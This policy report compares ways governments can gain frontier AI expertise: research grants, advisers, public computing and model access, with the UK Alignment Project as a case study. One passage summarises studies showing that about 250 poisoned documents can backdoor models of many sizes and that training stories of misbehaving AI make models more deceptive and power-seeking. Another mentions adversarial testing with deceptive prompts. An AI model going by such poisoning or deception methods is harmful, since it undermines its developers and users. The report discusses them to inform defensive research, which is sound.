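# How Governments Can Obtain Frontier AI Expertise: Funding University Research or Taking On Academics as Advisers

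## What is frontier AI expertise, and why do governments lack it?

Frontier AI expertise is the knowledge needed to test, interpret and predict the behaviour of the most capable AI models. Governments want it so that they can judge whether a new model threatens national security, write rules for its developer, buy AI systems for their own departments, and respond when something goes wrong. Most people who have it work for the companies that build the models. Fewer work in universities, and very few work for the state.

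A government can try to close that gap by paying universities to do AI research. It can also take academics on as advisers, whether on a panel, for a few days a month, or on loan from their university. The same professor might do either, but funded research usually produces published findings some years later, while an adviser can usually give an opinion within a week.

An AI model of this sort is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on enormous amounts of text and other data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether its developer has released it or still keeps it in-house. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put a number on "most capable": no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of standard tests. (A model can therefore drop off the frontier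 without anything about it changing.)

Frontier AI changes quickly, which complicates lawmaking. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a legal threshold tied to a model's characteristics becomes outdated and eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Developers also change their models' weights almost weekly. Expertise becomes outdated too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so a government has to keep updating its knowledge.

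### Four kinds of knowledge

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, sorts the specialists the US government would need in an AI emergency into eight groups by task, from safety researchers to people who trace contaminated training data. How people acquire their expertise matters more for choosing between funding research and seeking advice, and on that basis there are four kinds of expertise.

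Scientific understanding of how models work is the most academic kind of frontier AI expertise. In interpretability research, for example, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal computations that correspond to concepts such as honesty or lying. If this worked reliably, a tester could detect deception that was not apparent from the model's answers. Governments lack this understanding partly because nobody has it in full. Ball judged in 2025 that researchers do not fully, and arguably do not even mostly, understand how AI systems work.

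Training and testing models takes practical skill, much like a craft. Suppose a model gives useless answers to questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. The model may lack the knowledge, its safety training may suppress it, or the tester may have asked badly. Telling these apart takes practice, and often a version of the model without the safety training. Brundage and colleagues list other problems testers face: software faults that appear only after hours of testing, providers that switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded, and updates midway through testing that invalidate earlier results.

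People gain frontier AI expertise mostly by working on frontier systems, and companies do most of that work. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to United Nations University, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code, dataset sizes and training duration for several of the largest systems. Academics therefore can't learn these details from published work.

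Even skilled researchers can't learn about unreleased models unless the developer gives them access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) records that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that employs its own AI researchers) and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A professor who had studied the previous Claude model for a year would still have had to guess about the new one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might never release certain dangerous systems to the public, and instead keep them for internal use or for selected customers.

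The last kind of expertise is judgement about what findings mean for policy. In one scenario from the Institute for Law and AI, hackers steal the weights of a model with strong biological-design abilities and spread them online. How much the model would help an attacker is a technical question. Governments would also have to decide whether to warn hospitals, tighten checks on firms that synthesise DNA, or do very little, and there is no agreed scale for making that choice. Brundage and colleagues found that organisations differ substantially over what counts as a dangerous capability, and often do not state their criteria for passing or failing a model.

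Officials already have some of this judgement, since they know the law and what a minister can do, but they tend to lack someone who can translate between fields. The Institute's interviewees said that people with world-class knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biosecurity, are exceedingly rare. The Institute adds that specialists from two fields usually need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a common technical language.

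### Levels of model access

Skill in testing a model is of limited use without access to it. *Model access* means what an outsider is allowed to do with a model, and it can be roughly divided into levels.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Try the released product, like any customer | Everyday behaviour, though safety filters may hide what the model could do without them |
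| Programming interface (API) | Send queries in bulk from other software, sometimes before release | Systematic testing, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on data of the outsider's choice | Abilities that ordinary questions fail to bring out, and so a better upper estimate of the danger |
| Weights and activations | Inspect and alter the learned numbers, and the values that the model computes for each input | Interpretability work and the most thorough attacks |
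| Training records | Read what data went in, how the developer filtered it and what internal tests found | Clues to what the model may have learned, and to where the developer did not look |

Testers have "black-box" access when they can only send a model queries and read its outputs, "white-box" access when they can see all of its internals, and "grey-box" access when the arrangement falls in between. Black-box testers cannot try every possible question, so a clean result depends heavily on their ingenuity and may only mean that they never asked the right one. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that querying it had missed.

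Training records don't quite fit at the end of the table, since an outsider could read them without access to the model, or probe the weights without seeing the records. Both papers treat such information separately. But they disagree about fine-tuning on custom data, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access and Brundage and colleagues group with source code and documents as "outside-the-box". A government that negotiates for "grey-box access" should probably write down the specific permissions.

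In practice, outside evaluators get little access and little time. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received a model's internals, its training data or even basic documentation of its training. The deepest arrangements the researchers knew of, which involved the British and American governments' own testers and two non-profits, consisted of testing through an API plus extras such as a version of the model without safety training, some unpublished documents and one staff interview. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week.

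Companies have reasons to restrict testers' access to their models. A tester can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and someone who tests for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, supervised rooms and controlled interfaces can probably deal with most of the risk, and they may well be right, but the developer still decides whether to grant access. Neither a research grant nor a seat on an advisory panel automatically brings access.

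### Where the experts work

The Institute for Law and AI concluded that the overwhelming majority of American AI technical expertise is outside the federal government. It described where specialists work in some detail but did not count them. It interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, found no comprehensive database even inside the government, and called any map of the outside experts a best guess. It considered only US citizens because it was interested in people who could get a security clearance.

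Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security problems, and private firms together cover nearly the whole range of skills. Universities are strong in theory and in subjects such as interpretability, but their experts are scattered across many departments. Doctoral students seldom own shares in AI companies, which is an advantage for governments, but they eventually leave. Non-profits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, work on questions that companies neglect but have far fewer people. Research centres such as RAND and MITRE, which work independently under government sponsorship, have more staff with security clearances. The government has small groups of experts in its national laboratories, its defence research agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025.

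New AI doctorate holders also go mostly to industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that about 63% of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry, 32% to academia and below 5% to government. Many of these graduates will never work on a frontier model, so the figures indicate only the general direction in which talent is moving. However, the number of new doctorates rose 22% between 2022 and 2024 while industry's share stayed flat, and Stanford HAI attributes the growth to academia. A government that wants to fund university research therefore has somewhat more people to fund.

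Pay is the obvious reason so few choose to work for government. The Institute notes that top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal employees face six-figure caps. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, puts the ordinary federal salary cap at $195,200, or up to $250,600 with bonuses, and median pay for software engineers in industry at over $500,000. There is an exemption from the cap for critical posts.

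Pay can't be the only obstacle, though. Non-profit researchers expect lower pay on average, according to the Institute, and many of them do frontier work. The Institute did not investigate motives, but suggests that freedom to choose research topics, faster decisions and the wish to work on the newest models also draw people elsewhere. In December 2025 the US government announced its Tech Force, a scheme for 1,000 technologists to serve one or two years in federal agencies. By Mahmood's account, it received over 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the posts cover technical work in general, so the figure is weak evidence of whether people who could run a frontier evaluation would join.

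Experts who are willing to work for the government face a slow hiring process. Even the expedited American routes typically take three to six months. A Secret-level clearance adds several months, and clearance for the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often close to a year or more. Experts who hold company shares may have to sell them. Only citizens can get a clearance, and most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, though some have since become citizens. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country had fallen 89% since 2017.

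The Institute was writing about emergencies, when a delay of months would defeat the purpose. The same delay is only an inconvenience for a three-year research programme, and foreign researchers can usually work on publicly funded university projects that involve no secrets. The barriers therefore matter most for hiring and for advice that requires classified information, and least for funded research.

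### Fund, consult, borrow or employ

A government can *fund* research through a grant or a contract. Under a grant, the researchers normally propose the line of inquiry, choose their methods and publish what they find. The government uses a contract to buy something specified. American law, as quoted by the Institute for Law and AI, ties contracts to purchases "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". The researchers remain university staff in both cases.

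A government can *consult* academics, either individually as paid consultants or together on an advisory panel. A panel is a standing group of outside experts who serve part-time and give opinions or write reports. The US Department of Homeland Security had such a panel on AI safety, with members from AI companies, infrastructure operators and universities, but disbanded it in March 2025.

A government can borrow an academic through a secondment, in which a university or other employer lends someone to work inside the government for a fixed period.

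Or it can *employ* researchers of its own, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

This report compares funding university research with consulting or borrowing academics. How well either works may depend on whether government also employs experts of its own, because somebody has to choose which projects deserve a grant, understand the results, and notice when a distinguished adviser is wrong. Management scholars call an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge its *absorptive capacity*, and it depends on what the organisation's staff already know. The same lack of knowledge makes it hard to recruit experts, since the Institute found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate an AI specialist.

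US procurement guidance from 2011 includes a version of this idea, requiring agencies that use contractors for important functions to keep "sufficient internal capability" to evaluate the contractors' work and formulate alternatives. This is a sensible precaution, but it applies to all kinds of contractors and so isn't evidence about AI.

Some proposals would reduce how much a government needs to know. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine AI companies, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on the state's technical ability. Ball would have private bodies certify developers. The government would still approve the auditors' standards under the first proposal and authorise and oversee the certifiers under the second, so it would need staff who can tell a good auditor or certifier from a bad one.

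## Do university researchers know enough about frontier models to help?

Governments that fund academics or ask their advice assume that academics know things about frontier models that officials don't. This is partly right, because university researchers understand a good deal about how such models work in general and are good at devising tests. But few of them have trained anything close to a frontier model, and they know next to nothing about unreleased models.

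### Who builds the models, and with what

Industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to a list that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles by hand. The list is not a census, but industry's lead is hard to dispute. Stanford HAI counts one university model among the 95 on the list, plus five from collaborations between companies and universities. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) counted 15 academic models and 51 industry models for 2023, and noted that universities had led the count every year until 2014.

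The main reason is computing power. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power online. Among the best-equipped universities, Harvard, Princeton and the University of Texas at Austin had each bought or ordered between 300 and 600 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, by 2024. Klyman and colleagues compare those purchases with the 100,000 H100s on which xAI was training its Grok model. The gap is almost certainly wider now, since Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months.

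Research funding also varies widely between universities. Research spending at the best-funded tenth of American computing departments recently rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in one year, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed. A government will therefore find most academics who have worked with large models at a few universities.

Many of the people trained in AI leave universities. Klyman and colleagues report that new AI PhDs in North America were as likely to join a university as a company in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose companies. The recent growth in academia is small in absolute terms. Stanford HAI counts 145 new PhDs who stayed in academia in 2024, against 288 who went to industry, up from 79 who stayed in 2022. Some of those 145 may still leave. The Computing Research Association expects computing departments in the United States and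 Canada to grow from about 6,700 academic staff in 2024–25 to 7,500 two years later, with the most growth in postdoctoral posts, which are usually temporary.

Secrecy about both released and unreleased models makes all this worse. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

### What academics can study anyway

This evidence shows that academics don't build frontier models, but they may still understand them. Crash investigators can work out why an aircraft failed without having built it, as long as they have access to the wreckage, and academics similarly need access to the models.

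Academics can study quite a lot of models closely because many developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing weights without restrictions was the second most common way to release notable models in 2025, after access through an API. With the weights, researchers can fine-tune a model and examine its internals, which developers of closed models normally don't allow. An open-weight model less than a year behind the best would still count as a frontier model under Brundage and colleagues' definition. Findings about an open model may not hold for a closed one, though, and often only the closed model's developer can check.

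Smaller models can be informative too. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well on several standard tests as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. Stanford HAI attributes OLMo's performance to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. That work depends more on skill and patience than on a giant computing cluster.

Evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of chips makes research worse. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but there was no strong correlation between the amount of computing and whether the work came from academia or industry. This seems at odds with the figure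 of four GPUs, but companies don't publish papers on much of their largest work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looked at papers from leading language-technology conferences and reached the conclusion in its title. Both papers' results on citations reflect what other researchers find useful, which might not be what a government wants.

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes two recent findings that give a better idea of what people outside the companies can contribute. Both came from work on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that the university runs.

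In one study, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out how much malicious text an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to install a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that the attacker can exploit later. Researchers had mostly assumed that larger models would need proportionally more poisoned text, but the team found that roughly 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. One person could put that many documents online, so a government can't assume that only a well-resourced state could mount such an attack.

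In the other, Geodesic Research worked with the AI Security Institute to test whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave badly. The team built language models from scratch so that it could control all their initial training data. It wrote fake news, research articles and fiction in which AI systems behaved either well or badly, and mixed these into the data. Models trained on the bad examples became more deceptive and power-seeking, while good examples had the opposite effect. Positive stories had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the training data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic data in its own experiments.

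These are good results, but they are weaker evidence for universities than they first appear. Bristol, which hosts the machine, chose the examples and has an interest in flattering ones. A government body and a developer took part in the poisoning study, so nobody had to persuade them to pay attention. Geodesic's work is better evidence that a developer will use an outsider's findings. But a university team led neither project. At most, one can conclude that a professor with the same machine and skills could have run something similar, because neither experiment, as Bristol describes it, depended on seeing inside a commercial model.

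Some professors are building language models themselves. Pontus Stenetorp's group at University College London is building them for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and has used more than half a million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). The group is doing this partly to find out how much models generalise from their training data and how much they just memorise it. This matters for safety because a model that only memorises is less likely to work out a dangerous method that nobody has written down.

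Academics can also invent tests, and outside experts think modest sums would achieve a lot here. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers from academia, industry and civil society to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5. "Importance" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed over 100 people or cost over $10 billion. "Tractability" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability. Tests for deception and tests for hacking ability scored almost as high. Six of the ten most promising areas involved testing for dangerous capabilities.

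Interpretability scored lower than its reputation in universities might suggest. The experts rated eight areas as very important but not tractable on that budget, including some that involved a deep understanding of what goes on inside models. O'Brien and colleagues think such work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. The survey is a rough guide at best. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and most of the top areas were each rated by only three or four people. The experts were also rating their own fields, and researchers tend to be optimistic about what another $10 million would achieve in theirs.

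### Which kinds of expertise academics have

Academics understand the science of how models work, or at least as much of it as anyone outside the AI companies does. They also have some of the practical skills, such as fine-tuning open-weight models, attacking them and building tests for them. But very few have managed a training run across tens of thousands of chips, and that experience helps in judging whether a developer's account of its training is plausible.

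Of unreleased models they know no more than any other outsider, however senior they are.

Researchers' judgement about policy is harder to assess. A large university has specialists in biosecurity, law and machine learning working near each other, and a government could bring them together. But technical knowledge doesn't make a professor a good judge of what a minister should do, and officials may be better at this.

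Universities are therefore a reasonable source of better tests and better science, but unless their access improves, they are poorly placed to judge a model due out next month.

### Public computing in the United States

Governments can help ease the shortage of chips. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the main American scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has run as a pilot since January 2024. It combines publicly funded machines, mostly at universities, with computing time, software and model access from companies.

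Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, explain how a researcher gets time on it:

1. The researcher, who must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, submits a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year. It has to show how many GPU hours the experiments need and how the team arrived at that number.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round. They look at the method, the team's experience and whether the team is ready to start at once.
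3. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies computing matches the successful proposals to particular machines, and may reduce the amount.
4. The researcher hears within three months, and then needs one to three weeks to get set up.
5. The team uses its allocation within 12 months, reports on progress and makes its results openly available.

Researchers can also use a quicker route for small trials, with a decision within two weeks and up to three months on one machine. Most of the machines are open to researchers who are not American citizens.

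The rule on open results suits ordinary science but makes NAIRR awkward to use for studying, for example, how well a model can design a pathogen. But the scheme's priorities include interpretability, security and trust. It also lets applicants who only want government-funded machines hide their proposals from participating companies, which is useful for anyone planning to criticise one of them.

NAIRR's main weakness is its size. In January 2026 the pilot's publicly funded machines had 1,360 H100-class chips and roughly 2,100 older Nvidia chips, and NAIRR users have to share at least some of these machines with other scientists. Companies can also stop contributing. That month the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were "on pause", although Microsoft, IBM and others still offered theirs.

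In September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center on a five-year, $35 million award (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre will build a single national portal, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and turn the pilot into a lasting service. By the time of the announcement, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators.

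The $35 million award will make NAIRR easier to use but not much bigger. According to GrantExec's listing of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers operations and coordination, but not research or buying infrastructure. PSC's *NAIRR FAQ*, from the Pittsburgh supercomputing centre, puts the original plan's estimate of what NAIRR would need at $2.6 billion over six years. The award is far smaller, though the two sums are not directly comparable because the government pays for some of the machines separately. The NSF also has a programme for regional computing hubs, which will work with the new centre.

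Access will probably also remain concentrated. Allen and Taufer found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at America's top tier of research universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. They rightly regard this as a fairness problem. A government that mainly wants expertise might mind less, since experienced teams can start sooner, but it would then draw its grant-holders, reviewers and advisers from the same few departments.

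### Public computing in the United Kingdom

Isambard-AI opened in Bristol in July 2025 at a cost of £225 million. It contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*, and each includes an H100-class GPU. In its first year, over 4,000 people used it for around 1,000 projects, and every call for applications drew more demand than it could meet. Isambard-AI and Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge, make up Britain's AI Research Resource.

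Researchers who are new to supercomputers can apply at any time for up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. That is equivalent to fewer than five chips running continuously, or about what the typical academic in the 2024 survey already had, though perhaps with slower chips.

Large projects go through a competition. The British government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU hours. Each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, for use over six or 12 months. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, first checks that proposals are eligible. Applicants then score up to five rival proposals each, and anyone who misses the review deadline is automatically rejected. The organisers split the reviewers into pools so that applicants can't improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. The scores put proposals into three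 tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and a partial lottery then helps to decide among good proposals until the hours run out.

The earliest projects could start in late August, just over five weeks after the deadline, while the American process can take more than three months. Neither British route covers salaries, so a team needs a grant or an employer to pay its members.

The British call is also less suited to the study of AI itself. Its priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technology. A researcher who wanted to find out why models deceive would have had to present the work as something like the development of new algorithms. The government may also pause a project to make room for urgent national work. A minister who wants more academics to understand frontier models could change the list of priorities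 fairly cheaply, without buying more chips.

### How much of the computing gap this closes

The table compares these machines by how long each would need to supply the 8 million GPU hours in the British call. It assumes that all the chips are equally fast and never idle, which makes the older ones look better than they are.

| Computing available | Chips | Time to supply 8 million GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
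| Typical academic in the 2024 survey | About 4 | About 228 years |
| Harvard's purchase, announced in 2023 | 384 | About 2.4 years |
| NAIRR pilot, newest public chips only | 1,360 | About 8 months |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 2 months |
| xAI's cluster in 2024 | 100,000 | A little over 3 days |

The largest single British award is equivalent to running 160 chips for a year. That is 40 times what the typical academic had and about one six-hundredth of what xAI had in 2024. Isambard-AI would be around 0.03% of the world's total AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

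Public computing therefore closes much of the gap for experiments on small and medium-sized models. A university team with 160 good chips can train models from scratch, repeat the runs with different data and study the internals of open-weight models. It can't train a frontier model, and no planned expansion of NAIRR or Isambard-AI looks likely to change that.

### Access to the companies' models

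Computing time does not give academics access to closed models. They depend on the developers' schemes for that, and these mostly offer ordinary access at a lower price.

OpenAI's programme for research on AI risks and social impacts gives successful applicants up to $1,000 of credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* states that the credits last 12 months and work only with publicly available models. Anthropic also gives free credits to researchers who study AI safety. Its *What is the External Researcher Access Program* states that the scheme covers only the standard models, not unreleased ones.

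OpenAI is more generous to academics who use its models for other kinds of science. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each participant a year of access similar to a $200-a-month subscription. That is worth about $2,400 at list price, while a researcher studying what could go wrong with the model gets at most $1,000. Regular use teaches people something about a model's strengths and oddities, but little about how the model works.

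Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten schemes that were open to academics in September 2026, six of them run by developers. Six of the ten offered credits, two offered user accounts, one offered computing time and one offered a mixture. The schemes were clear about who could apply but vague about what happened next. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven did not report whether anyone had used the access or what came of it. Lavinda had expected many hidden conditions that only a university could meet, but found only three.

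Universities can also be an obstacle. In a case study, Lavinda won an AI workspace with 25 seats and, following university policy, asked the IT department for permission to use it with students on public data. Lavinda received a ticket but still had no substantive reply 18 days later. One researcher's experience at one university can't show how common the problem is, but it's a good reason not to treat the number of accounts a developer gives away as the number of academics using them.

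None of this lets academics do much more than query a finished product. NAIRR has an option for researchers to collaborate more closely with individual companies, which might lead to more access, but the terms depend on the company. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* gives examples of organisations that have tested its models, and names the British and American governments' institutes and the non-profit METR, but no university. An academic who wants deeper access may do best to work with one of those bodies.

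Deeper access carries a risk of leaks, and Charnock and colleagues point out that supporting outside testers also takes up developers' staff time. A government could help by paying for some of that time, or by including access for a few university teams in its own agreements with developers.

The existing schemes solve the cost problem for small studies that only need to query a public model. They do almost nothing to help researchers study a closed model's internals, and nothing to help them learn about unreleased models.

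### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Testing a closed model for dangerous behaviour often means asking it for things its developer forbids. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, probably many times and with deceptive prompts. The company's monitoring systems may be unable to distinguish these requests from a terrorist's. The company could close the account, which would end the study, or in principle sue the researcher for breaking its terms or bypassing its safeguards.

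The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a promise that researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly will not face these penalties. A company can make this promise voluntarily, but the promise may be narrow and the company can withdraw it. A government could instead write the protection into law. That would be firmer, but somebody would have to define "good faith" well enough that criminals couldn't claim the protection too.

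Researchers accepted into a developer's research scheme do not necessarily get this protection. Anthropic tells applicants to its safety programme that they remain bound by its usage policy. Lavinda's analysis found that five to seven of the ten schemes, depending on how one reads their terms, did not specify who would be liable for what users did. A cautious university lawyer could reasonably object to a project on those grounds, even if the company would never have sued.

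A safe harbour would cost a government very little, and more academics would probably run adversarial tests on released models and publish the results, including academics whose universities would not currently let them try. It would help most with closed models, because academics who download an open-weight model have no account to lose, although they still have to respect its licence. A safe harbour would not give anyone access to weights, training records or unreleased models, and a developer that disliked outside scrutiny could respond by tightening its filters.

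## What does a government get when it funds university AI research?

When a government pays a university for AI research, it mainly wants findings. It may also get tools such as tests and software, trained people, a network of experts whom officials can consult, and influence over a field's research topics. These often arrive before the findings, and some cost much less.

The UK's Alignment Project is a good example because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs it, published its rules, timetable and a list of winners. *Alignment* research is about how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control.

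### The first round of the Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million and partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, charities and companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and private investment for ideas with commercial potential. Winners could also get help from AISI's scientists. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply.

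AISI received far more applications than it could fund. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on social media that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund needed another £13–17 million to support them.

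New partners then put in £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million share of the new money raises an obvious question about independence. On 20 February 2026, AISI announced 60 winners. They came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). About one in 13 applicants got funding, and the average works out at around £450,000 per project.

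The average award is decent for a university grant but small for a research programme. It is about a seventeenth of the $10 million per research area that O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts to consider.

### From a question to a usable answer

The government starts to learn well before the research begins, because to write a call for proposals, its staff have to decide what they don't know and who might be able to find out. AISI began with two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* splits these into questions for each discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that an economist or a mathematician could go straight to the relevant part without first learning the whole field.

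The table shows the steps of a project from that point on. The dates for the middle steps are planned dates from AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025).

| Step | Timing | What the government can learn |
|---|---|---|
| AISI publishes its questions | 30 July 2025 | Where its own knowledge runs out |
| Researchers send short proposals | By 10 September 2025 | Who is interested, and what they would try |
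| Shortlisted teams spend four weeks developing their plans with an AISI scientist | Mid-September to mid-October 2025 | Ideas that nobody has published, and what they would cost to test |
| A panel assesses the full proposals | Decisions due in November 2025, winners announced in February 2026 | Which approaches other experts find convincing |
| Teams do the work and report on milestones | Usually 6 to 24 months | Early results and dead ends |
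| Teams send a final report | From mid-2026 to early 2028 | Findings, and whether the team delivered what it promised |

AISI allowed a week to sift the short proposals. Each could run to about 1,200 words, so 800 of them could have totalled nearly a million words. A delay would be unsurprising, but there may not have been one, because AISI may have told the winners privately before February.

The four weeks of joint drafting are probably the most useful part of the design. An ordinary research council accepts or rejects a finished proposal. During joint drafting, a government scientist could tell a professor which version of a question would help, and would also learn how the professor was thinking. AISI kept these scientists, whom it calls research sponsors, off the final assessment panel so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write.

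Once a project starts, AISI pays monthly in arrears, and only after the team has reported on its milestones. Officials therefore learn about the team's progress long before a journal publishes anything. A large university can easily cover the costs in the meantime, but a small non-profit may not be able to.

The wait for an answer depends on the project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general. If teams started on schedule after the February announcement, the quickest could have finished in July 2026, a year after AISI published its questions, and the slowest will finish in early 2028, more than two and a half years after. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a model that led the field in July 2025 would have dropped off the frontier before almost any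 of the final reports arrived.

Someone in government then has to use the report. AISI made "actionable" one of its five selection criteria, so applicants had to explain how their findings would reach people who could apply them. Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, writes that research at the institute "translates unusually directly into policy and action", and recalls helping to word an international agreement on AI safety, the Seoul commitments, within days of arriving. Irving was also encouraging people to apply for jobs at AISI. Both examples involve experts who already work in government, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a minister would hear of a finding from a professor at Yale.

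### Two of the funded projects

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. An *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It is like a ball rolling across a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors on the training data. With an ordinary optimiser, the ball loses energy and settles in a valley, and it's hard to predict which one. Two equally low valleys may correspond to models that behave quite differently in situations the training didn't cover.

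Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps moving because it doesn't lose energy. Researchers can calculate the probability of finding it in any particular region. The project will test the method at a larger scale and check whether changing one component of the model makes training faster. It will also study whether researchers could use this predictability to steer training towards a complicated solution that behaves well and away from a simpler one that doesn't.

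Governments now test a model after its developer has trained it. If this project succeeds, officials might one day ask a developer, before training begins, to estimate the probability that the process will produce a badly behaved model. That is a long way off. The method would have to work on models far larger than a university can train, and developers would have to adopt it, which they will do only if it performs about as well as what they already use. A clear failure would also be useful, because officials would know not to rely on the method.

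Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading a project that applies *mechanism design* to AI. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested participants to produce it. Auctions are the usual example. The team will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs that involves. It will also study what AI systems should remember, since a company can build an AI negotiator that forgets last year's deal, which it can't make a human do.

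This is closer to a decision a government might face. Suppose a health service uses an AI agent to negotiate with drug companies. Officials would have to decide whether the agent should remember how each company behaved last time, and whether the companies' agents should be allowed to remember too. With a good theory, they could predict the probable effects of each rule without anyone having to examine the inside of a frontier model. The weak point is the assumption that AI systems respond to rules and incentives as the theory predicts, which someone would need to check on real systems.

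Some other projects are further from use. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one by Benjamin Van Roy, which aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. Another, led by John Duchi, will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Some of the money went outside universities, including to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board. LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can read.

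None of these five projects tests for dangerous capabilities, which is where O'Brien and colleagues' experts thought modest sums would achieve the most. AISI does much of that testing itself and seems to have used the fund for questions its own staff had less time for.

### How much of each return the government got

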